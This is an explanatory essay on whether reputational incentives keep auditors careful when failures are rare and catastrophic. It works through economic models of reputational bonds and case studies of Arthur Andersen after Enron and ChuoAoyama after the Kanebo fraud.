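# Can reputation discipline auditors when failures are rare and catastrophic?

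## How reputation is supposed to keep an auditor honest

An auditor is an outsider hired or appointed to check a claim and report on it. The best-known kind is the accountant who examines a company's financial statements. Credit rating agencies do similar work when they grade how likely borrowers are to repay, and so do safety certifiers when they pass or fail products and structures such as medical implants and dams. A newer kind is the AI evaluator, an outside organisation that tests an AI developer's models or reviews its safety claims.

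In most of these trades, the party under examination (the paying client) chooses the auditor and pays the fee. The people who depend on the report (the relying public), such as investors, patients, residents or users, usually pay nothing and have no say in who writes it. This gives an auditor a reason to be lax, meaning to save effort or please the client by passing what a careful auditor would question. Regulators and courts discourage laxity. According to a long-standing argument in economics, reputation does too, because an auditor stays careful if it expects that passing bad work would lose it trust, and then clients and fees. This argument is less obviously persuasive for an auditor whose worst mistake may come to light once in fifty years, or never, than for a restaurant whose customers taste the food the same evening.

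### Why companies buy a check that nobody can check

Managers prepare the accounts that outsiders use to judge them. In *Audit Quality*, Arruñada (2000) argues that this creates the demand for auditing, because lenders and shareholders discount figures from an interested party and will deal with a company on better terms if an independent expert has checked the figures first.

In a simplified version of the loan market in *The Market for Liars* (McLennan and Park, 2003), a company wants to borrow 100. It has a 90% chance of repaying if it is in good condition and a 50% chance if it is in bad condition. A lender who believes the auditor's favourable report must ask for 111 back to break even on average. A lender who thinks that the auditor passes everybody, and that half of the companies are bad, must ask for 143. Having an auditor whom lenders believe therefore saves a sound company about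 32 in repayments whenever it succeeds, so it will pay a good deal for one. *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing* (Simunic and Stein, 1986) cites a survey of 881 small, closely held American companies, of which 132 bought audits voluntarily, and 57% of those buyers gave credibility with outsiders as their main reason.

Audit quality is hard for outsiders to judge. DeAngelo (1981), in *Auditor size and audit quality*, defined it as the market's estimate of the probability that an auditor will both discover a breach in the client's accounting system and report it. Outsiders observe neither step, and an auditor who looked hard and found nothing signs the same opinion as one who barely looked. Arruñada points out that the two steps are also linked, because an auditor who would rather not report a problem can deliberately avoid finding it.

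Using an audit does not reveal its quality. A lender eventually learns whether the borrower repaid, but most borrowers repay whether their auditors were careful or lax. Economists call such a service a credence good because the buyer must take its quality on trust even after consuming it. The paying client sees more of the work than anyone else but may not want it done well. According to Arruñada, a company whose finances have deteriorated would prefer a dependent auditor whom everyone else believes to be independent.

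Anne Beyer, an accounting scholar at Stanford, told LaPlante (2007) that "usually a failed audit is only revealed when there's a disaster", and by then it is too late. Smaller failures do surface when a company has to withdraw published accounts and issue corrected ones, known as a restatement, but not often. Doxey, Mathews and colleagues (2025), in *The State of Audit Quality*, found that material misstatements in the accounts of American public companies have been rare since 2007, against a customary benchmark of 5%, and seem to be getting rarer. The market value lost around their disclosure came to about 0.025% of the market's average value in a year. Nineteen of the twenty audit committee members they interviewed called audit quality in the market strong. That may well be right, but restatements include only misstatements that somebody found, so a low count could reflect either good auditing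 or poor detection.

### The premium as a bond

In *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, Klein and Leffler (1981) asked when a seller will keep a promise about quality that no court enforces. The managers in their model care only about money. The model also assumes conditions that make reputation more effective. Buyers know whose product they bought, tell one another about bad quality at no cost, and all stop buying from a seller for good after one deception.

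Even under these conditions, a firm in an ordinary competitive market cheats, because competition has pushed the price down to the cost of honest production. An honest firm expects to earn nothing above its costs, so it has nothing to lose by cheating. Honesty is profitable only if the price exceeds cost. For an auditor, that surplus is a rent it earns because outsiders trust it. Klein and Leffler's condition for honesty is that the present value of all future rents must exceed the one-time gain from cheating. They compare the price premium to "protection money" that customers pay, and a firm's spending on its brand to collateral that it forfeits if it cheats. In this sense, an auditor's reputational bond is the present value of the rents it would lose if outsiders found it lax.

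The bond fails if everyone knows the date on which a firm will close. No premium is high enough to keep the firm honest in its last period, because it has no later sales to protect. Buyers foresee this and refuse to pay for quality in that period, so the firm has no reason to be honest in the period before it either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. Klein and Leffler avoid this problem by assuming that nobody knows the closing date.

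How large must the premium be? Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, derived the prices at which sellers have no wish to cut quality. The simplest case, as it appears in the earlier working paper, *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation* (1980), is

p(q) = c(q) + r × [c(q) − c(q₀)]

where p(q) is the price of work of quality q, c(q) is its cost, c(q₀) is the cost of the poorest work that the law allows on the market, and r is the interest rate over one period, the time that buyers need to notice. Say that a careful audit costs 100, the barest legal one costs 60, and r is 5% a year. If buyers notice poor quality after a year, the premium is 5% of 40, or 2. If they need ten years, compounding raises it to about 25.

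The premium climbs much further when buyers may not notice bad work. Shapiro's example is a product's safety features, which are hard to judge even after purchase. That version of the model divides the interest rate by the chance that buyers observe true quality in a given period. With a chance of 1% a year, the premium on the same audit becomes 200, twice what the audit costs to perform. A stricter legal minimum would help by shrinking the saving from bad work. If the barest legal audit cost 80 instead of 60, each of these premiums would halve.

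Any premium attracts new competitors. Klein and Leffler expected them to compete by spending on their brand names, which uses up the profit but leaves the price, and therefore the incentive, in place. McLennan and Park are less hopeful. In their model, the smallest bribe a reputable auditor will take equals the chance that outsiders detect it times the value of the auditor's future fees. With a fee of 1 a year and a discount factor of 0.95, those fees are worth 19. If a bad client fails half the time, and every failure exposes the false report, the smallest bribe is 9.5. As the share of reputable auditors in the market grows, however, the premium each can charge eventually falls, and so does the smallest bribe each will take. Past a certain share, honest reporting collapses, so reputation works in this model only if there is a barrier to entry.

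DeAngelo explained why an auditor's size might matter, and Simunic and Stein lay out the steps of the argument. An auditor's first year with a client is expensive because it has to learn the business. Competing auditors bid below cost for that year and expect to recover the loss from later fees, which exceed the cost of later audits. The auditor loses those later surpluses if the client leaves, so the client can pressure it by threatening to go. But an auditor that gives in also risks losing the surpluses it earns from its other clients.

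Reputation should deter large firms more than small ones. Suppose every client is worth the same, refusing to bend will certainly lose one of them, and exposure will lose them all. An auditor with ten clients gains by bending unless the chance of exposure is above 10%. For an auditor with a thousand clients, a chance above 0.1% is enough to deter it.

Simunic and Stein had reservations about this argument. When they wrote, nobody had shown that auditors learn about their clients in the way it supposes, and they found the link between the size of the bond and the chance of discovering a breach very vague. Evidence on prices did little to show whether the bond existed. One study of 397 American audits found that the eight largest firms charged no more than others, and perhaps slightly less, while a study of 136 Australian companies found that they charged significantly more. Large firms may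 also have lower costs, which would let them earn rents without charging higher prices.

### The condition in one line

The whole argument comes down to a comparison that an auditor could make before any single job. It stays careful if

c ≤ d × a × L

On the left, c is what the auditor gains from laxity, by saving effort or keeping the goodwill of a client who might otherwise leave. On the right, d is how much laxity raises the chance of a visible failure. Clients of careful auditors collapse too, so if a visible failure follows 1% of careful audits and 6% of lax ones, d is the difference, 0.05. a is the chance that outsiders blame the failure on the auditor's laxity rather than on bad luck or the client alone. L is the value of the rents the auditor would then lose, which is the whole bond if every client leaves and less if some stay.

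If c = 1, d = 0.05 and a = 0.8, the expected penalty is 0.04 × L, so L must be at least 25. If the failure is a hundred times rarer, with d = 0.0005 and everything else unchanged, L must be at least 2,500. At an interest rate of 5%, a bond of 25 corresponds to permanent rents of 1.25 a year, and a bond of 2,500 to rents of 125 a year, though the auditor would still save only 1 by shirking. Delay raises the requirement further. If the failure would surface only after ten years, the rents at stake then must be worth about 4,070 to equal 2,500 today. None of these figures include the harm to the public that relies on the audit.

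It is also easier to deter laxity on a single job than on many at once. Suppose an auditor has 100 clients and a bond of 25, just enough to keep it careful on any one of them when d is 0.05. If it is lax on all 100, it saves 100 and can lose at most 25. Klein and Leffler allow for this, since the cheating firm in their model lowers the quality of everything it sells at once. To deter laxity on every job, the bond must exceed the total saving, even if a scandal is certain.

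Reputation can therefore do its work only under five conditions.

1. Failures surface. People outside the auditor and its client must be able to see that something went wrong, and see it more often after lax work than after careful work. Rogerson (1983), in *Reputation and Product Quality*, showed that good firms can still win more customers when buyers judge quality imperfectly, because fewer of their customers leave dissatisfied. That helps where there is a steady supply of mildly bad experiences. Where failures are few and enormous there is no such supply, and outsiders learn little about an auditor from a clean record.
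2. Outsiders blame the auditor. A company can fail in a recession, or its managers can run a fraud good enough to fool a diligent accountant. In McLennan and Park's model an investigation follows every failure and always finds the truth, so a is 1. A real inquiry may take years and end without a finding.
3. Those who learn of the failure can take their business away. The relying public has no business to withdraw. It can only distrust the auditor's reports, and this hurts the auditor if paying clients then find its name worth less to them. Clients may also have few other auditors to turn to, or may like a lax one.
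4. The bond is large enough. This is a question about rents and not about revenue: an auditor with a large turnover and thin margins has little to forfeit. The bond may be ample beside what laxity saves and still be tiny beside the harm.
5. The person who chose laxity bears the loss. The auditor in the formula is a single decision-maker, whereas an audit firm may have thousands of staff. A partner whose pay depends on one big client, and who will retire before the trouble surfaces, faces a different sum from the firm's.

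Seven cases test these conditions. They range from Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed in 2002 after the fraud at its client Enron, to a company that tests AI models.

### Reading the share prices of an auditor's clients

Much of the evidence in the accounting cases comes from event studies. A researcher picks a date when news about an auditor broke and uses past data to estimate how each client's shares normally move with the market. Subtracting that expected movement from the shares' actual movement around the date gives the abnormal return. If the market fell 1% that day and a client's shares, which usually track the market, fell 3%, the abnormal return was −2%. One client's result may be due to chance, so the researcher averages over many clients and often compares them with the clients of other auditors.

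The method suits the bond argument because trust in an auditor is tied to its name. Beyer and Sri Sridhar modelled investors who are unsure of an auditor's integrity and revise their view with every report it issues. In their model, a bad audit at one company therefore lowers the share prices of the auditor's other clients. Arruñada explains how this loss reaches the auditor. A client that leaves loses what it had invested in the relationship, while a client that stays has an audit that convinces fewer people and can be expected to demand a lower fee.

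Clients' shares may also fall for another reason, which is called the insurance explanation. Investors who lose money on misleading accounts may be able to sue the auditor, so a share in an audited company comes with something like an insurance policy backed by the auditor's wealth. If a scandal threatens to ruin the auditor, its other clients' shares may fall because it could no longer pay much to anyone who sues it, even if no investor doubts the figures it approved. In Beyer and Sridhar's model, an auditor with little capital is more careful because one lawsuit could bring heavy losses, so audits could improve even as the insurance shrinks.

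An event study of Ernst & Young shows how hard it is to separate the effect of an auditor's reputation from the insurance investors get from being able to sue it. *Client-firm market reaction to regulatory action against a major accounting firm* (2003) examined the share prices of Ernst & Young's clients after regulatory action over the firm's alleged gross negligence in the Lincoln Savings and Loan fraud. Distrust of the audits and loss of insurance would both lower share prices, but the study found only limited evidence of a fall. The auditor mattered more to clients that were in financial distress, growing fast or volatile. Both explanations fit this result, because such companies have the most to gain from believable accounts and their shareholders are also the most likely to need someone to sue.

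Timing helps a little if some news damages an auditor's credibility well before it threatens its solvency. The test is cleaner in a country where investors seldom recover money from auditors, because shares there have little insurance value.

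## Arthur Andersen after Enron

Arthur Andersen was one of the five largest accounting firms in the United States when its client Enron, a Houston energy company, went bankrupt on 2 December 2001. Nine months later, Andersen stopped auditing public companies. If lost trust can ruin a large auditor, the effect should be visible in Andersen's client list and its clients' share prices.

### The scandals before Enron

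Enron was far from Andersen's first audit failure. *Andersen's Fall from Grace* (Brickey, 2003), a legal study of the prosecution, describes the earlier case of Colonial Realty, a Connecticut property company bankrupted by fraud. Andersen paid $3.5 million to settle with the state in 1993 and $10.3 million to settle federal fraud charges in 1996. In 1999 it agreed to pay another $90 million to settle the remaining claims.

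Waste Management, which Andersen had audited since 1971, was a bigger client and a worse failure. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American public companies, found that Andersen had knowingly or recklessly issued false reports on it from 1992 to 1997. Waste Management corrected its past earnings by $1.43 billion, the largest restatement the SEC had seen. In June 2001 Andersen settled without admitting wrongdoing, paid a $7 million fine and accepted a court order against further violations. Three of its partners paid fines totaling $120,000. The SEC suspended a fourth from practice, whom Andersen had by then promoted to head global risk management.

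*Audit Quality and Auditor Reputation* (Skinner and Srinivasan, 2012) lists settlements by Andersen of $27 million over its audits of Waste Management, $110 million over Sunbeam and $217 million over the Baptist Foundation of Arizona. These total $354 million, a little more than one month of the firm's American revenue, which the Los Angeles Times put at $4 billion a year in *Company Fading From Big 5 Picture*.

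Skinner and Srinivasan report that Ball (2009), in *Market and Political/Regulatory Perspectives on the Recent Accounting Scandals*, dated Andersen's first client losses to 2000 and early 2001. Andersen still had 2,311 public audit clients in the United States on 31 August 2001, ten weeks after the Waste Management settlement, according to AccessWDUN's *Blue-chip clients jumping ship at Andersen* (2002). Even if the scandals had damaged trust in the firm, it remained one of the largest auditors in the country.

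### From the restatement to the Supreme Court

Enron had kept large debts out of its accounts by placing them in partnerships that it treated as independent. Accounting rules allowed this only if outside investors put up at least 3% of a partnership's capital at their own risk and Enron did not control it. One partnership, Chewco, needed $11.49 million from outside investors. According to the Texas State Board of Public Accountancy's *Petitioner's Amended Complaint*, reserves funded by a related Enron partnership covered about $6.6 million of this, and an Enron employee ran Chewco. In November 2001 Enron revised its accounts for 1997 to 2000, all of which Andersen had approved, to include Chewco and the related partnership. The revision cut reported profits for the four years by $405 million and added at least $561 million to Enron's debt in each year.

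On 16 October 2001 Enron announced a quarterly loss of $618 million and a $1.2 billion cut in shareholders' equity, and the SEC opened an inquiry the next day. According to Brickey's chronology, Andersen's Enron team started shredding documents on 23 October. It stopped on 9 November, a day after the firm received an SEC subpoena. Andersen publicly admitted the destruction on 10 January 2002, and Enron dismissed the firm a week later.

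On 14 March the government unsealed an indictment charging the whole American partnership with obstruction of justice. A Houston grand jury had approved it the week before, according to the Department of Justice's *News Conference* (2002). The trial opened on 7 May, and the jury convicted the firm on 15 June. Andersen ended its public audits on 31 August, by which time its American workforce had shrunk from 28,000 to fewer than 3,000. In October the court fined the firm $500,000.

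The Supreme Court reversed the conviction on 31 May 2005, too late to save Andersen's audit practice. It held that the law on "corrupt persuasion" applies only to people who know they are doing wrong and whose conduct is linked to a particular proceeding (Congressional Research Service, 2005). The jury instructions had required less. The New York Times reported that the Court did not decide whether Andersen had acted with criminal intent.

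Most of the clients that left Andersen before the verdict did so after 8 March. About three dozen of its 2,311 clients had left by that date, according to AccessWDUN. *Competition for Andersen's Clients* (Kohlbeck, Mayhew and colleagues, 2008) used a different database and counted fewer than 20 departures in January and February combined. Departures rose to between 20 and 40 a week after the indictment and peaked at 80 in the week after the trial began. More than 720 public companies had left by the verdict, according to the Los Angeles Times.

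### The share prices of the other clients

The best-known evidence that investors lost faith in Andersen's work is *Shredded Reputation* (Chaney and Philipich, 2002), which measured abnormal returns for Andersen's clients in the S&P 1500, an index of American companies, around dates on which Andersen came under scrutiny. In the three days after Andersen admitted shredding documents, the 284 clients lost about 2% of their value, an average of $37.1 million each. Clients of the Houston office, which had audited Enron, lost about 4% (Vanderbilt University, *Vanderbilt study ties public perception of auditor reputation to companies' market value*, 2002).

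The bond argument predicts this pattern. Enron's troubles were already public, so the news on 10 January concerned the auditor, and shares in the companies closest to the people responsible fell furthest. But if investors feared that Andersen had compromised its independence for fees, the clients that paid it most for non-audit work should have suffered most, and Chaney and Philipich could not show that they did.

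Nelson, Price and Rountree (2008), in *The market reaction to Arthur Andersen's role in the Enron scandal*, offered a different explanation for the whole pattern. The price of oil dropped sharply during the same three days. Andersen's clients were in a different mix of industries from the clients of the other four large firms, and the mix in Houston differed from that in the rest of Andersen's client list. Nelson and her colleagues found that the oil price and industry mix together produced significantly worse returns for Andersen's clients than for its rivals' clients, and for its Houston clients than for its clients elsewhere.

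The usual calculation does not catch this, because it subtracts the movement of the whole market, not that of energy shares. Suppose that energy shares fall 6% because oil gets cheaper, while all other shares stay flat. If energy companies make up 5% of the market, the market falls 0.3%. If they make up 20% of an auditor's clients, the clients' shares fall 1.2% on average, and if they make up 60% of one office's clients, that office's clients fall 3.6%. For shares that normally track the market, a researcher would record abnormal returns of −0.9% and −3.3%, even though no investor had considered the auditor. These invented figures reproduce both original findings, including the larger fall in Houston that had looked like the strongest sign of distrust.

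Nelson and colleagues also examined two other Enron-related events and found little support for a loss of reputation in either. In *International effects of the Andersen accounting and auditing scandals*, Handley-Schachler and Li found no significant effect on Andersen clients in the United States or Britain, and only a brief one in Australia. These results don't prove that investors were indifferent, because three days of noisy prices could hide a fall of half a percent. But the average loss of $37.1 million, or about $10.5 billion across 284 companies, should not be taken as the cost of Andersen's lost reputation.

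In *Auditor Reputation, Auditor Independence, and the Stock-Market Impact of Andersen's Indictment*, Krishnamurthy, Zhou and Zhou (2006) found that shares in a broad sample of Andersen's clients fell on news of the indictment. They fell significantly more when the fees a client paid suggested that Andersen was less independent of it. Among clients that quickly dismissed Andersen, shares did better for those that named another of the big firms as its replacement than for those that named a smaller firm or none.

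They read this as a loss of faith in the audits. The link with fees supports that reading but has other possible explanations. A company that paid Andersen heavily for tax advice and consulting as well as auditing had more to replace if the firm closed. A big new auditor brings credibility, but it also has more money to pay damages if investors sue, which is the insurance explanation again. By March, bad news about Andersen's honesty was also bad news about its survival, so it is hard to tell from share prices which of the two investors were reacting to.

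### Which clients left first

Asthana, Balsam and Krishnan (2007), in *Audit Firm Reputation, Auditor Switches, And Client Stock Price Reactions*, compared clients that left Andersen early with those that left late. Those that left early tended to have the strongest corporate governance and to have lost the most market value on news of Andersen's Enron audit. Clients with the closest ties to Andersen stayed longer. Share prices rose in the three days around the announcement of a switch, and rose more for companies that had earlier lost more market value.

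The rise in companies' shares when they announced a new auditor is better evidence than the January falls that Andersen's name had become a burden, because cheaper oil in January does not explain the rise. Some of the gain, though, may have reflected investors' relief that the company would have an auditor at all.

Barton (2005), in *Who Cares about Auditor Reputation?*, examined clients' decisions to leave Andersen. Those that left sooner were more visible in the capital markets. They had more analyst and press coverage, larger institutional holdings and more active trading in their shares, and had recently raised more money by issuing securities. Most went to another of the five large firms. This fits the idea that companies buy audits to convince outsiders, since the most visible companies were the quickest to replace an auditor whose reputation was in doubt. The fit is incomplete, because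 companies with more debt, or whose managers owned fewer of the shares, left no sooner or later than the rest, although conflicts of interest with lenders and shareholders are supposed to be a main reason for wanting a trusted auditor.

It is less clear what the departing clients distrusted. From April to June 2002, rival firms took over many of Andersen's local offices by hiring their partners and staff. Kohlbeck and colleagues found that 70% of the clients still with Andersen when a rival took over their office moved to that rival. Where no large rival took over the office, Ernst & Young won the most clients, with 26%. The researchers could not track individual accountants, but most clients who could keep their audit team under a different firm's name seem to have done so.

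Their figures for Houston support the same conclusion. Of the 49 Houston clients in their data, 13 (27%) had left before the first office sale on 15 April, compared with 45 of 151 (30%) at the other offices that no large rival bought. If companies had thought Houston audits were especially bad, Houston's clients should have been the first to leave. They may have found it harder to replace auditors who knew the energy business, but there is no sign that clients left the office that had audited Enron sooner than they left the others.

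### Distrust or the criminal charge

About 95% of the clients in Barton's sample stayed until after the indictment. Taken alone, this suggests that the indictment destroyed Andersen and that reputation had little to do with it. The indictment was so dangerous partly because a firm convicted of a felony could not audit public companies without a waiver from the SEC, which would not promise one. Even a finance director who fully trusted the local Andersen team had to consider that it might lose the right to sign the company's accounts by the summer.

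The dates when clients left Andersen may not show when they decided to leave, because many were in the middle of their annual audits when the scandal broke. Kohlbeck and colleagues warn against reading too much into the dates, since a new auditor could hardly have taken over after the client's financial year had ended. Some companies that left in April may have decided to do so in January.

Merck, Freddie Mac, Delta Air Lines and FedEx dropped Andersen before its indictment became public on 14 March, Delta after 53 years. According to CFO, Andersen had lost three of its ten largest clients, including Enron, by the time it was charged. On 12 March, Paul Volcker, the former Federal Reserve chairman who was leading an attempt to reform the firm, described "a run on the bank because everyone else is running" (Las Vegas Sun, *Reforms may be too late*, 2002). Clients can join such a run with very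 little distrust of the audits if each fears being among the last to find a new auditor.

Even these early departures do not show that distrust alone drove clients away. The Justice Department confirmed on 10 January that it was investigating possible crimes, the same day that Andersen admitted the shredding, so at no point after the admission was audit quality the clients' only worry. The departures were also few. Three dozen clients left in about ten weeks, a rate of 8% or 9% a year, which would have been painful for a firm of this size but probably survivable if the rate had not risen.

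Most likely, distrust was already driving away some of Andersen's best clients, and the charge made that damaging loss fatal. A merger might have saved the practice, but the press reported that possible buyers, including Deloitte, feared taking on liability for Enron. Ball asked whether the SEC or the market killed Andersen, and called such attempts to separate their effects somewhat conjectural.

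Andersen's earlier scandals mattered more to the government than to clients. Prosecutors had given the firm a deferred prosecution agreement over Colonial Realty, and it asked for another over Enron. This time prosecutors insisted that Andersen admit wrongdoing as a firm, and it refused. Brickey argues that Andersen's record made the decision to prosecute unsurprising, since an injunction, a censure and large payments had done little to change its conduct.

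Andersen was charged with obstructing justice, not with bad auditing. If it had audited Enron just as badly but kept its documents, it would have faced lawsuits and lost clients, but it might still exist. So even if the collapse frightened other auditors, the clearest lesson for them was to stop shredding documents once the SEC opens an inquiry.

### A large bond and a larger client

Andersen had about as much to lose as any auditor. Enron was its second-largest American client and paid it $52 million in 2000, including $27 million for consulting, according to The Globalist's *Enron Engulfs America*. Those fees were 1.3% of the firm's American revenue. On DeAngelo's reasoning, if fees are a fair guide to rents, Andersen should have refused to give in to Enron once the chance that giving in would destroy the firm exceeded 1.3%.

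At a meeting in February 2001, senior people at Andersen raised concerns about how Enron booked profits from its partnerships and about Andrew Fastow, who ran one of the partnerships while serving as Enron's chief financial officer. They estimated that Enron's fees could reach $100 million a year, judged that they could manage the risks and kept the client, according to documents released by congressional investigators and described by Fox News (2015). David Duncan, the lead partner on the account, received a memo saying that the firm should find out whether the SEC would accept the partnership arrangement. He later told investigators that nobody had done so.

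At $100 million a year, the chance of ruin needed to justify refusing rises to 2.5%. The people at the meeting may well have thought the chance was smaller. Enron's managers were hiding information, and Fastow had described Chewco falsely even to Enron's own directors. Andersen had also survived Colonial Realty, Waste Management and Sunbeam with its practice intact. Someone who judged by that record would have expected another scandal to end in a settlement. Although the bond was nominally large, the firm had little reason to believe it would ever forfeit all of it.

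One disaster among 2,311 clients does not show that reputation never made Andersen careful, because nobody can identify the audits that went well for that reason. A comparison with its rivals is more informative. *Was Arthur Andersen Different?* (Eisenberg and Macey, 2004) analysed about 1,000 large public companies from 1997 to 2001 and found no evidence that the problems behind restatements were unique to Andersen. If they were not, the market did not single out the worst auditor. The other large firms had similar reputations at stake and, by this rough measure, similar failures.

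### The firm's name and the partner's client

Enron was a small client for Arthur Andersen as a whole but a very large one for its Houston office. Its audit fee alone was $25 million, while Merck, another of Andersen's ten largest clients, paid $4.1 million, according to CNN Money (2002). Kohlbeck and colleagues counted 49 Houston clients, which paid a total of $43.1 million in audit fees. Without Enron, the office would have lost a large part of its business, and the partner in charge could have spent most of a career on the account.

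A scandal at Arthur Andersen hurt everyone who worked under its name. Suppose that trust in the firm was worth $4 billion, shared equally among its roughly 2,000 American partners, so each had $2 million at stake. Suppose also that lax auditing of Enron added four percentage points to the chance that outsiders would discover it and abandon the firm. The firm's expected loss is then $160 million, but the lead partner's is only $80,000. If losing Enron would reduce that partner's future pay by more than $80,000, the partner is financially better off giving in to Enron, even when the account is worth far less than $160 million to the firm.

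Personal penalties can narrow this gap, but the ones Andersen's partners had seen were modest. The largest individual fine over Waste Management was $50,000, with a suspension of at least five years. The pressure to bring in fees had probably grown after Andersen lost its consulting arm in an arbitration in 2000. Average partner pay fell by about $100,000 the following year, according to an estimate in Consulting Magazine's *The Collapse of Arthur Andersen* (2009).

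A firm that wants to protect its reputation from its own partners can let people who do not depend on the client make the final decision. Andersen had such people in its Professional Standards Group, which ruled on difficult accounting questions. Brickey recounts that one member, Carl Bass, objected to some of Enron's accounting. Enron's chief accounting officer, a former Andersen employee, asked Andersen to remove Bass from Enron matters, and Andersen agreed. More than 85 Andersen accountants left for jobs at Enron between 1989 and 2000. The Los Angeles Times' *Andersen's Reputation in Shreds* described how Andersen's auditors had their own floor in Enron's headquarters, carried Enron identity cards and sometimes wore Enron golf shirts.

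Some evidence suggests that the trouble in Andersen's Houston office went beyond Enron. Krishnan (2005), in *Did Houston Clients of Arthur Andersen Recognize Publicly Available Bad News*, compared the office's clients with Houston companies that used other large auditors. Andersen's clients were slower to reflect bad news in their earnings. This is compatible with the finding that Andersen as a whole was no worse than its rivals, since a national average can hide one weak office. An investor who saw only the firm's name on an audit report would have had trouble distinguishing the Houston office's work from that of other Andersen offices.

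The Houston office explains only part of the failure. Senior people outside the Enron team helped decide to keep the client, and the firm as a whole let Enron choose which of Andersen's experts to listen to. Partners in Chicago and London also destroyed documents. Andersen's leaders had strong reason to protect the firm's reputation from a single partner's interests, but they did not use the means they had to do so.

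Andersen argued that a few people in Houston were to blame, and Duncan pleaded guilty to obstruction. But the Houston office was not a separate legal entity, so beyond the individuals, prosecutors could charge only the whole partnership. Thousands of employees who had never worked on Enron lost their jobs, while many partners moved to competitors, which paid Andersen $100,000 per partner to release them from their non-compete agreements. The firm's reputation was gone, but partners whose clients followed them could keep much of its value.

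## ChuoAoyama after the Kanebo fraud

Japan offers a clearer test of reputation than the Andersen case because investors there rarely sued auditors, so the insurance explanation has little force. Skinner and Srinivasan, who studied the fall of the audit firm ChuoAoyama, describe such lawsuits as virtually non-existent at the time. Shareholder suits in general had become more common, but shareholders lost most of them and settlements were unusual. Japanese companies also listed in the United States were a partial exception because American securities law applied to them.

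### From Kanebo to Misuzu

ChuoAoyama was one of Japan's four largest audit firms and belonged to PwC's international network. It was formed in April 2000 by the merger of Chuo, which had 310 partners, and Aoyama, which had 37. Chuo had already missed accounting frauds at Yaohan Japan, Yamaichi Securities and Ashikaga Bank. The merged firm still audited about 21% of the listed companies in Skinner and Srinivasan's sample from fiscal 2001 to fiscal 2004.

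Kanebo, a cosmetics and textiles maker and longtime ChuoAoyama client, hid losses by leaving 14 weak subsidiaries out of its consolidated accounts. In April 2005 it admitted overstating its income by about ¥200 billion ($1.9 billion) over five years. According to *Reputation of Low-Quality Big 4 and Non-Big 4 Auditors* (Murase, Numata and Takeda, 2013), Kanebo's debts had exceeded its assets by about ¥250 billion in fiscal 1998, and its managers wanted to avoid bankruptcy. Prosecutors arrested four ChuoAoyama accountants in September 2005 for helping with the fraud, and three pleaded guilty the following March.

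On 10 May 2006, Japan's Financial Services Agency (FSA) barred ChuoAoyama from most of its statutory audit work for July and August (*Disciplinary Actions against an Audit Firm and Certified Public Accountants*, 2006). According to the Japanese text of the order, the firm's partners had knowingly certified false accounts for five years in a row, and its internal reviews were deficient. No large Japanese audit firm had received such an order before, and the financial community had expected a modest fine.

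In February, PwC had sent senior auditors from the United States and Britain to overhaul the firm. On the day of the order, PwC announced that it would split the business. A new firm called Aarata took about 900 accountants and some of the most prominent clients, including Toyota and Sony, while the rest of ChuoAoyama resumed work in September under the name Misuzu. In December, news broke of serious accounting irregularities at another client, the brokerage group Nikko Cordial. PwC announced on 20 February 2007 that Misuzu would close, though some newspapers reported that Misuzu's own managers had made the decision. Misuzu stopped work on 31 July. PwC's Japanese firms had audited 24% of the sample by market value in fiscal 2005, compared with 9% for Aarata two years later.

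### The clients that left

Skinner and Srinivasan started with the roughly 2,200 companies listed on the two main sections of the Tokyo Stock Exchange in February 2008. They added about 200 that had delisted since 2004 to avoid studying only survivors. ChuoAoyama audited 469 of all these companies in fiscal 2005, the year that ended in March 2006. Company filings included the date the client changed auditors for 453 of the 469.

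| What the client did in 2006 | Clients | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Returned to Misuzu, with no other auditor in between | 99 | 22% |
| Hired an interim auditor, then returned to Misuzu | 199 | 44% |
| Moved to Aarata | about 52 | 11% |
| Left for an auditor outside PwC's network | about 103 | 23% |

The other large audit firms lost 1.2% of their clients that year, and ChuoAoyama had lost only 1.7% the year before. After controlling for size, growth, debt, profitability and industry, Skinner and Srinivasan found that a ChuoAoyama client was 23 percentage points more likely than expected to change auditors in fiscal 2006, not counting moves to Aarata.

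Skinner and Srinivasan then ranked clients by how far they had moved away, from those that waited for Misuzu to reopen to those that left for good. Larger companies moved further, as did companies with more growth options, whose value lay largely in future projects that outsiders find hard to judge. They measured growth options by the ratio of a company's market value to its book value. With Aarata's clients left out, a one-standard-deviation increase in size raised the odds of a move further away by 55%, and the same increase in the market-to-book ratio raised them by 46%. Companies whose president or chairman was among the ten largest shareholders were more likely to stay.

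This is roughly what the bond argument predicts, since a large company with distant shareholders has more use for a believable audit than one whose owner runs it. But foreign ownership, overseas sales, debt and the riskiness of the shares should have mattered for the same reason, and none of them made a reliable difference. Large companies may also have left partly because they could find a new auditor more easily. So many companies were looking for one at once that the FSA doubted whether all of them could find even a temporary auditor, and rival firms short of staff may have preferred large clients.

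Many of Andersen's clients followed their accountants to new firms. Skinner and Srinivasan could check whether ChuoAoyama's clients did the same, because in Japan the responsible partners sign audit reports in their own names. Of the 108 clients in this part of the data that went to auditors outside PwC's network in 2006, none had a report signed by a partner who had signed for ChuoAoyama the year before. But after Misuzu closed, ShinNihon, Ernst & Young's Japanese affiliate, audited 165 former ChuoAoyama clients, and 53% of them had at least one of their old partners. The companies that left in 2006 gave up partners who knew their business, which makes it more likely that they wanted a different audit.

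Murase and colleagues followed a wider group of clients that included those listed on exchanges for younger companies. Of 815 ChuoAoyama clients, 66% had gone to Misuzu by spring 2007 and 9% to Aarata. Another 17% had chosen one of the other three large audit firms, and 8% a smaller one. Foreign investors held an average of 13% of the shares in clients that chose a large rival, compared with 9% for those that went to Misuzu and 8% for those that went to smaller auditors. When the researchers considered all client characteristics together, foreign ownership no longer predicted clients' choices, but size and a listing on an established exchange did. Their model explained little of the variation in those choices.

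In both studies, about three quarters of the clients stayed with one of PwC's two firms after three accountants had pleaded guilty to helping with Japan's largest corporate fraud. When most clients stay, deterring laxity takes a larger bond. In the earlier example, an auditor with 1 to gain from laxity needed to expect a loss of 25 if outsiders blamed it for a failure. If it would lose only 23% of its future rents when blamed, those rents must be worth about 109 to deter the same lapse.

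### How much the suspension explains

Clients may have left more because of the FSA's suspension order than because they had lost trust in ChuoAoyama. Japanese law requires a company to have an auditor at all times, so ChuoAoyama's clients had to find another one for July and August. A company that had already found a new auditor and explained its business to it had done much of the work of switching, and might keep the new auditor out of convenience. Murase and colleagues describe the clients as forced to change auditors. Skinner and Srinivasan treat the departures as a response to poor quality, but they concede that the suspension may have caused some departures for reasons unrelated to quality.

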